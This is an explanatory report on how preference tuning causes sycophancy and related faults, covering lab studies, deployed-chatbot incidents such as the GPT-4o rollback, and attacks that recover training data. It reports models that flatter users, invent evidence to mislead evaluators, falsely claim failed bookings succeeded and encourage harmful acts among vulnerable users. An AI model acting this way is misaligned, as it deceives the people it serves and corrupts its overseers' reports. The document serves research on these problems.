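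Sharma and colleagues' other experiment is more informative because it used only false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use ten percent of their brains, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The sycophantic replies, which agreed with the user, were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for detail. For the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the sycophantic reply above the detailed correction 45% of the time.

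Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the false replies with the explained corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so they had less reason to enjoy the flattery, but some were persuaded by the false replies.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to suit the user's opinion, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell.

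**Warranted and unwarranted agreement.** In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. On a test set of 299 examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

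| Dataset | Raters | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

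The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. For valid factual claims, for instance, the margin was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Their conclusion is a fair summary of the averages, but tuning can amplify even a small bias. The 23.4-point margin in Chatbot Arena is also hard to dismiss, because it concerns claims that a good reply should challenge. The overall margin in that dataset rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, though in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

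**When sycophancy appears.** Ratings may still not be the main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Averaging their scores across the three models gives:

| Sycophantic behaviour | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference tuning |
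|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. One model, OLMo 3, sided with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference tuning and 94% after further training with verifiable rewards.

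These results fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. But they don't rule out a role for human raters. Whoever wrote or selected the example answers may have favoured agreeable ones. All three models were also trained with DPO or a similar method instead of a separate reward model, and Lambert says that many teams without access to human preference data use AI feedback. Yang and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that a model can become sycophantic without much contribution from preference tuning, but weaker evidence about how large sets of human ratings affect commercial models.

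Using an AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness or empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the same model trained with judges instructed to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

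### Errors that people miss

A rater may also approve a wrong answer because they don't have enough time to find the mistake. Wen and colleagues tested whether tuning makes this more common. In a reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the evaluators also saw a model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, the students had ten minutes per program. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after tuning, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

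| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after tuning | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

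Tuning barely improved correctness, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing at random. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after tuning, so the change was not caused by a few gullible people. They also tried at least as hard, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

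The tuned reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The tuned programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow, which left students relying on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of those and still fail most of the full set. (No ratings were involved in training the programming model. It earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate the students' checks.)

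In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the original paper's findings. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The model being trained received passages cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

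Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the Chatbot Arena setup with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, while the other changes were enough to stop the reward hacking. They did not rerun the other two setups or the study with human evaluators.

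Wen and colleagues measured how often people were fooled by model outputs, and the critique does not invalidate those error rates. It does undermine the claim that an ordinary, well-run RLHF pipeline would produce such outputs. The experiment is better read as a test of what happens when whoever gives the reward lacks the information to judge. This can happen because of bugs or because a rater has only three minutes to check a 5,000-token passage.

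### Feedback from users

Contractors usually judge replies to prompts that reveal nothing about the contractors themselves, but users reveal a great deal, and a model can learn to treat them differently as a result. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had other language models simulate users who rated chatbot conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They repeatedly collected these rated conversations and tuned the chatbots on them with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

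In one scenario, the user asks for a flight or another booking, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The tuned chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewards the chatbot for encouragement. Although the chatbot had already received safety training, within a few rounds it learned to encourage the user.

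Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% did. Short descriptions of those users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The tuned chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in conversations with them and behaved properly with the other 98%. It still targeted them when their descriptions contained other cues instead of gullibility. The majority may offer so little protection because the formula for the ideal policy applies to each prompt separately, and the description of the user is part of the prompt.

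Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using an AI judge to remove harmful conversations often reduced the problem, but the booking chatbot then switched from lying to a subtler tactic, talking users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

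Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments do not show how many real users do. Evidence from a deployed product points to milder problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes reward models that predict whether a user will press thumbs-up. Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the reward models scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when people were saying thanks and goodnight, which led to the kind of sycophancy that made OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. The developers concluded that these reward models were unsuitable for direct tuning and used them only to help rank candidate replies. They do not mention the targeting of vulnerable users.

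A chatbot can also treat users differently without further tuning. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

People who deliberately give false ratings can distort a model as well.

### Loss of variety

Tuned models tend to repeat themselves from one request to the next. Some of this repetition would occur even with perfect ratings, because strong tuning concentrates probability on the highest-scoring reply.

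Raters can add to the effect by preferring text that seems familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that annotators tend to favour replies to which the pretrained model assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would preserve this bias.

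To see how much a slight bias could matter, suppose that A, B and C are equally good, but raters choose a reply that is twice as likely as its rival 52% of the time. If this preference grows in proportion to the logarithm of the reference probability, then:

r(y) = 0.115 × log p(y)

Substituting this into the formula for the ideal policy raises each reference probability to the power 1 + 0.115 / β before rescaling. At β = 0.1, A rises from 60% to 80% and B falls from 30% to 18%. C falls from 10% to 1.7%, although nobody thinks it is a worse reply.

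Measurements of real models are broadly consistent with this, but they don't isolate the raters' contribution. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that training on example answers preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After tuning, between 40% and 79% of questions in TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. That may be what users want for a factual question, but it is more of a problem in fiction, where Google's Gemma models often name characters Elara and other models often use Elias. Repetitive training examples can cause this too. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

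The loss can be severe even when the task is to choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and over 94% of calls gave the same one. On some prompts, the odds in favour of that option exceeded a million to one, too high for the usual randomness settings to overcome. The paper attributes this to post-training for following instructions, of which preference tuning is only a part.

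Outputs don't always become less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* also reports that, with some models and datasets, outputs are more varied than the text they are supposed to resemble. The evidence that preference tuning reduces variety is reasonably good, but it is still unclear how much of the reduction comes from raters preferring what is familiar.

### Whose judgements the data record

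Most companies say little about who their raters are. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and he asks how working conditions affect these workers' choices. Wen and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's raters, by contrast, as untrained, anonymous users who often spend as little as a minute on a judgement.

A few datasets record much more about the people behind the ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many places, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their experience with language models and how they wanted the models to behave. A pseudonymous code links each rating to the participant's survey answers. PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good reply and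 focused on value-laden and controversial subjects, where people are most likely to disagree. Researchers can compare the ratings of younger and older participants, for example, which is impossible when a dataset contains only anonymous choices.

Community Alignment, the dataset whose raters were least inclined to reward agreement, covers five countries and aims to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative groups of raters may be better at penalising unwarranted agreement. Its margin for invalid moral claims differs from Chatbot Arena's by almost 26 points, which is enough to take the idea seriously. But Chatbot Arena's voters were comparing different companies' models on their own questions, while Community Alignment's annotators may have approached the task with values in mind. These figures don't show how much of the difference would remain if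 both groups rated the same replies under the same instructions.

Changing the individual raters makes much less difference when they are recruited in a similar way. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT predicted the choices of contractors who were not in the training data almost as well as those of the contractors who were. This provides little evidence of how people outside OpenAI's hiring process would have chosen.

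Whether a rater also wrote the prompt may matter as much as the rater's age or nationality. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, about whether the same person should do both. The person who wrote the prompt knows what it meant but may prefer replies that agree with them. A second person avoids that problem but has to guess what the prompt meant, and cannot easily continue a long conversation in the writer's place.

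Even with a representative sample, the developer must still decide whose preferences count when people disagree, because a single score cannot satisfy everyone. Studying that disagreement requires records like PRISM's, which link each rater's choices to their background and views. Those details could also help someone identify the rater.

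## Field tests and incident reports from deployed chatbots

Laboratory experiments on reward models mostly use simulated judges, and researchers can repeat a training run with one thing changed. A company that runs a chatbot can see how real people react to its models, but it seldom retrains a model just to find out what caused a problem in an earlier one. Its evidence comes mainly from A/B tests and incident investigations.

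In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a model and compares how the users behave. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in behavior too large to be chance must come from the versions. But the test covers only the reactions that the company records, and if the versions differ in several ways, the company cannot tell from the test which of those differences mattered.

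After an incident, the company works backwards from a fault that somebody noticed. It has training records that outsiders never see, but it decides what to publish. It also usually has no second model, trained without the suspected cause, to compare with the faulty one. Published incidents don't show how common such faults are, because nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed.

### A reversed sign in 2019

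The oldest case comes from a research project rather than a product. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue book passages. Raters saw a passage with four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. Their instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used PPO with a KL penalty to tune GPT-2 against it.

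A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the reward model scored lowest. According to Ziegler and colleagues, reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model's output stayed close to natural language. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it was given. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only once it had finished.

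The formula for the ideal policy gives a similar result. In the example with replies A, B and C, reversing the scores at β = 1 raises the probability of A, the lowest-scoring reply, from 60% to 84% and lowers that of C from 10% to 0.7%.

This is the only one of the four cases whose cause is clear. The reward model had learned well enough what raters disliked most, and the code then rewarded the policy for producing it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater halt a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. This works only if raters see new outputs while the policy is changing, and InstructGPT's raters did not.

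The project had a second, much less obvious unintended result. The researchers also tuned GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. After 60,000 ratings, the model was copying whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each source and found 29 accurate for news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 6 for each from the untuned model.

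Raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. They even preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human summaries, 89% and 97% of the time. In this case the code worked as intended, and the model learned to copy because raters rewarded copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were judging accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary was copied. They said they missed this because they collected ratings too fast for proper quality control.

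### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered them. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two post-mortems, that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

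OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI tunes its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the model use information it has about a user.

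OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering agreement, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.4 points towards agreement. The reference model writes each reply half the time, and β is 0.1. With any one of the changes, the ideal policy agrees 0.25% of the time. With two it agrees 12% of the time, and with all three 88%. A developer who tested the changes one by one would see almost no flattery. (OpenAI's changes were not all rewards, so this is only an analogy.)

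OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before it launched the update, but none of those it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. The company already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Some of the experts who try each model by hand thought this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched, which it later described as "the wrong call".

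The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were now also a training signal. A model that had learned to flatter people into pressing thumbs-up would be expected to pass. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short test can't show whether users who enjoy the praise at first later stop trusting it.

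**Contribution of thumbs ratings.** OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, so the cause almost certainly lay somewhere in the update, though not necessarily in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Separating these causes would take further training runs, each leaving out one change, and OpenAI reported none in either post-mortem.

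Some of the flattery may instead have come from GPT-4o's system prompt, which had nothing to do with ratings. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier one supposedly told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". OpenAI's own account gives this explanation some support, since the company relied on a new system prompt to reduce much of the harm on Sunday night. But an instruction can also suppress a habit that came from training, so the success of that fix does not show where the flattery came from.

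OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It would give more weight to testing by hand, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even small updates. It also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let users choose between several personalities.

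GPT-4o stayed in use after the rollback, and the most serious allegations concern the model in general, not those few days in April. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Wall Street Journal investigation cited at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations, and counted at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. Some of the cases involved other AI models. These associations do not establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, and they are even weaker evidence that a reward signal did. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

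### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta tuned a chatbot on users' reactions and measured the result in a live test. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which used the hearts that people can add to a Meta AI reply by pressing and holding it. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart.

Meta chose hearts over thumbs-up after checking which new users were still active in their second week. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of first-day replies had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that the replies made users stay, because people who already like a product may both press hearts and come back. The published results do not include return rates for the models that Meta then tuned.

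Han and colleagues trained the reward model on one million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They raised the share of hearted replies to 10% so the model had enough of them to learn from. Given one new reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely heart them. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the researchers used a separate safety reward for that problem.

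They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For all three, they weighted a helpfulness reward model at 0.7 and a safety reward model at 0.3, both trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and varied only the weight on hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
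|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on a test set | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, so this is the best causal evidence in any of the four cases. Increasing that weight raised the number of hearts by 9.7% and 28%. The absolute gains were small, at 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies.

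The smaller gain is also less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance 3.4% of the time. They treated every prompt as independent, although Meta had randomised users rather than prompts, and one user can give many hearts. If this clustering made the variance 17% larger than they assumed, the result would miss the usual 5% threshold. The 28% gain would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times what they assumed.

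Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because comparisons don't determine where the score's zero point is. The gaps between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.07 implies that raters would prefer the untouched version's reply to the lightly tuned version's about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies 56%. The larger loss is noticeable, but milder than "16%" sounds. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights.

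People tend to press the heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The heavily tuned model learned to say goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye each time. One high-scoring answer to a simple greeting was that it had been nice chatting. Both tuned models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the untuned one.

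The goodbyes that attracted attention cannot explain most of the gain in hearts. If a reply with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% should add only about 2% to the total. The change in tone probably contributed more. Replies became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. This pattern is consistent with an effect of tone, but the A/B test cannot prove it because nobody assigned tone at random.

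Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only in the heavily tuned model. The lightly tuned model said "bye" nearly three times as often as before, which could count as hacking under a broader definition, but they did not see it repeat farewells. They judged the lighter weight a healthy balance and suggested that a future version might reward hearts only when a reply also scored well on helpfulness. *CharacterFlywheel* ruled out direct tuning on thumbs-up.

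Meta also found that, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. A company could therefore use the score to predict users' reactions before a release. But Meta had not tuned any of those ten versions directly on hearts, so they had not been trained to exploit the reward model's errors. Han and colleagues advise using the score only together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

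### Goblins

The choice of personalities that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o rollback also caused problems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI looked for a cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

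ChatGPT users could select a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt alone could account for some of this, since a model told to be playful and nerdy may well mention goblins more often.

To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs the model produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Without such a bias, the figure should be around 50%. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward, so it's hard to say how strong the bias was.

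OpenAI also does not say whether this reward was learned from human ratings. It could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices, or from an AI judge given a written description of the personality. The case is therefore evidence about reward signals in general, and it does not establish that raters caused the goblins.

Human raters could easily have produced the same result, though. As OpenAI points out, a single "little goblin" in an answer can be harmless or even charming. Someone comparing two replies to one prompt cannot see that the same joke has appeared in many other replies, so a reward learned from such comparisons would not penalise the repetition.

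Training rewarded goblin mentions only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt, although an ideal policy would have left responses to other prompts unchanged. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, by contrast, behaved badly only with the vulnerable 2% of simulated users. A developer cannot assume either outcome, because one network handles all the prompts and the reward does not determine how far a habit will spread.

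OpenAI believes that a feedback loop helped. Some of the rewarded outputs contained creatures, the company reused model-written outputs as example answers for later training, and the next model wrote about creatures more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers turned up many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

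This explanation rests on better evidence than the one for GPT-4o. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task and tracked the habit with and without the prompt. It did not report the decisive test, retraining a model without the reward, so the estimate of how much the reward contributed is still rough. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, as one would expect if the habit was spreading through training data.

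OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. It had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it also added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. OpenAI published a command that users who missed the goblins could run to remove the instruction.

### What developers measure in 2026

Developers report on sycophancy mainly in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that they publish with a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic included sycophancy in a broader alignment assessment, which also examined the model's capacity for sabotage and whether it could tell that it was being tested. According to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic reported in the April 2026 card for Opus 4.7 that the model was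 less sycophantic than the company's earlier models and other leading models. The 92% figure measures honesty, not how often the model avoids flattery.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The caveat matters because a model that disagreed with everybody would get the best score on a test that counted only agreement. A useful test has to penalise both unearned praise and needless discouragement.

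OpenAI claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, Digital Trends reports. Without the underlying rates, readers can't tell whether that was a fall from 15% of replies to 4% or from 3% to 0.8%. Outside tests also suggest progress, but they focus more on vulnerable users than on everyday flattery. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Neither result shows why the models improved, because developers change data, rewards and instructions together between models.

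OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance, a problem close to sycophancy, among users under 18. OpenAI built its main safety tests around difficult cases from real use that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average conversations. It adds that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets have changed.

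## Experiments on recovering personal data from tuned models

People type things into chatbots they would not want strangers to read, and developers tune models on some of those conversations. Researchers have tested whether the tuned models reveal any of this data. A model has *memorised* a record if someone can get it to produce a near-copy. *Extraction* means recovering training records from a model, sometimes without knowing any of their text in advance. In *membership inference*, the tester already has a record and tries to tell whether the developer trained the model on it. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, someone whose message was in the training data of a debt-advice chatbot probably asked for debt advice.

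A model can produce text that matches a record without having memorised it. Any competent model will close the bracket in the Python fragment "range(10", whether or not it trained on that line. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) therefore gave the start of each test record to two models, one that had trained on the records and a control that had not. They counted a record as memorised only if the first model's continuation differed from the original by no more than about one character in ten and the control's differed by more.

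### How to read a success rate

Researchers usually report the success of membership inference as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen training record a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A test with a high AUROC can still be poor at identifying individual records. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on one model. When they made the test strict enough to flag only one in 1,000 records from outside the training data, it found 15.4% of the training records. If 100 of 10,000 tested records were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 15 and wrongly flag about 10, so about 40% of the flagged records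 would be false positives. If 5,000 of them were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 770 and wrongly flag about 5.

(The false-positive rate is itself uncertain. Liu and colleagues report results for 508 prompts, so a single false alarm would already exceed one in 1,000.)

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that membership attacks can demonstrate leakage but cannot set an upper limit on it. Liu and colleagues' results illustrate how a test can understate leakage. Thirteen versions of older tests scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on their models, while their new test scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on the same models.

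### One record at each stage of training

A rated conversation can enter training as an example answer, as preference data for the reward model, or as a prompt for tuning the policy. Pappu and colleagues measured how much a model memorised from each use. They had Google's Gemini Ultra write 6,554 short Python programs, of which 2,992 opened a file. In 1,489 of those, they replaced the file path with one of 100 invented paths that looked like personal data, such as a folder named after a Megan Collins. Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs. They used the 3,562 programs that did not open a file to test whether the model memorised whole examples. They tuned Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters.

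After training directly on all the programs as example answers, the model had memorised 319, or about 9%, of those used to test memorisation of whole examples. After reinforcement learning on other data, between 43% and 47% of the 319 remained memorised, depending on the KL penalty. The paper's summary says that a majority remained memorised, which slightly overstates this result. The penalty had a much larger effect on how often the model produced the invented paths. They appeared in 54.8% of completions before reinforcement learning and in the same share afterwards with a strong penalty, but in 12.6% with a penalty a hundred times weaker.

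**Reward model.** Using the programs only to train the reward model left far less in the policy.

| How the programs were used | Whole examples memorised | Invented paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training on the text | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference method (Gemma 2B) | 18.2% | 0.6% |

The reward model learned its training examples well, clearly separating the programs with invented paths, which the researchers had labelled good, from those with ordinary file paths, which they had labelled bad. But the policy receives only the reward model's scores, which contain very little information about the text being scored. The researchers also weakened the KL penalty to see whether the policy would memorise more. In one run, the policy over-optimised and wrote nothing but "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python, without memorising anything.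 The reward model had probably come to favour comments, because they made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the programs used to test whole examples, and the researchers had labelled all of those programs good.

These figures describe the policy. Pappu and colleagues did not try to recover records from the reward model, which trained directly on the text. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) raises a related concern about live products that use a reward model to choose between replies. Each choice reveals a little about the preference data, and nothing limits how much is revealed over many queries. This is an argument for setting a formal limit, but it does not show that anyone has recovered a rating this way.

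Pappu and colleagues gave the tuned model the first 50 tokens of prompts used in reinforcement learning and checked whether it produced the next 50. It did so for fewer than 0.5% of them, even after 70 passes through the training data. The rate was slightly higher for the larger Gemini Pro but stayed below 1%.

The last row of the table shows Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that also trains the policy directly on the compared outputs. The IPO policy memorised about 20 times as many whole examples as the policy that learned through a reward model, but the two results aren't perfectly comparable because the researchers used Gemma models for IPO instead of Gemini Nano-1. The IPO policy produced hardly any of the invented paths, so the method does not expose every kind of detail equally.

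The same record can pass through several training stages. Before starting DPO, developers often train a model on the preferred replies as example answers. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that this step already exposes the rater's choice, because the model trains on the preferred reply and not the rejected one.

### Whether a comparison was in the training data

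Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) ran membership tests on models tuned with DPO and PPO in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. Their test measures how much tuning raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. DPO trains the policy to increase nearly the same measure for every pair in its data, so those pairs tend to score higher on the test. With PPO, the policy never trains on the replies in those pairs.

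They used answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the answer with more votes counted as preferred, and texts about films, where the more positive one did. The AUROCs for recognising a whole comparison were:

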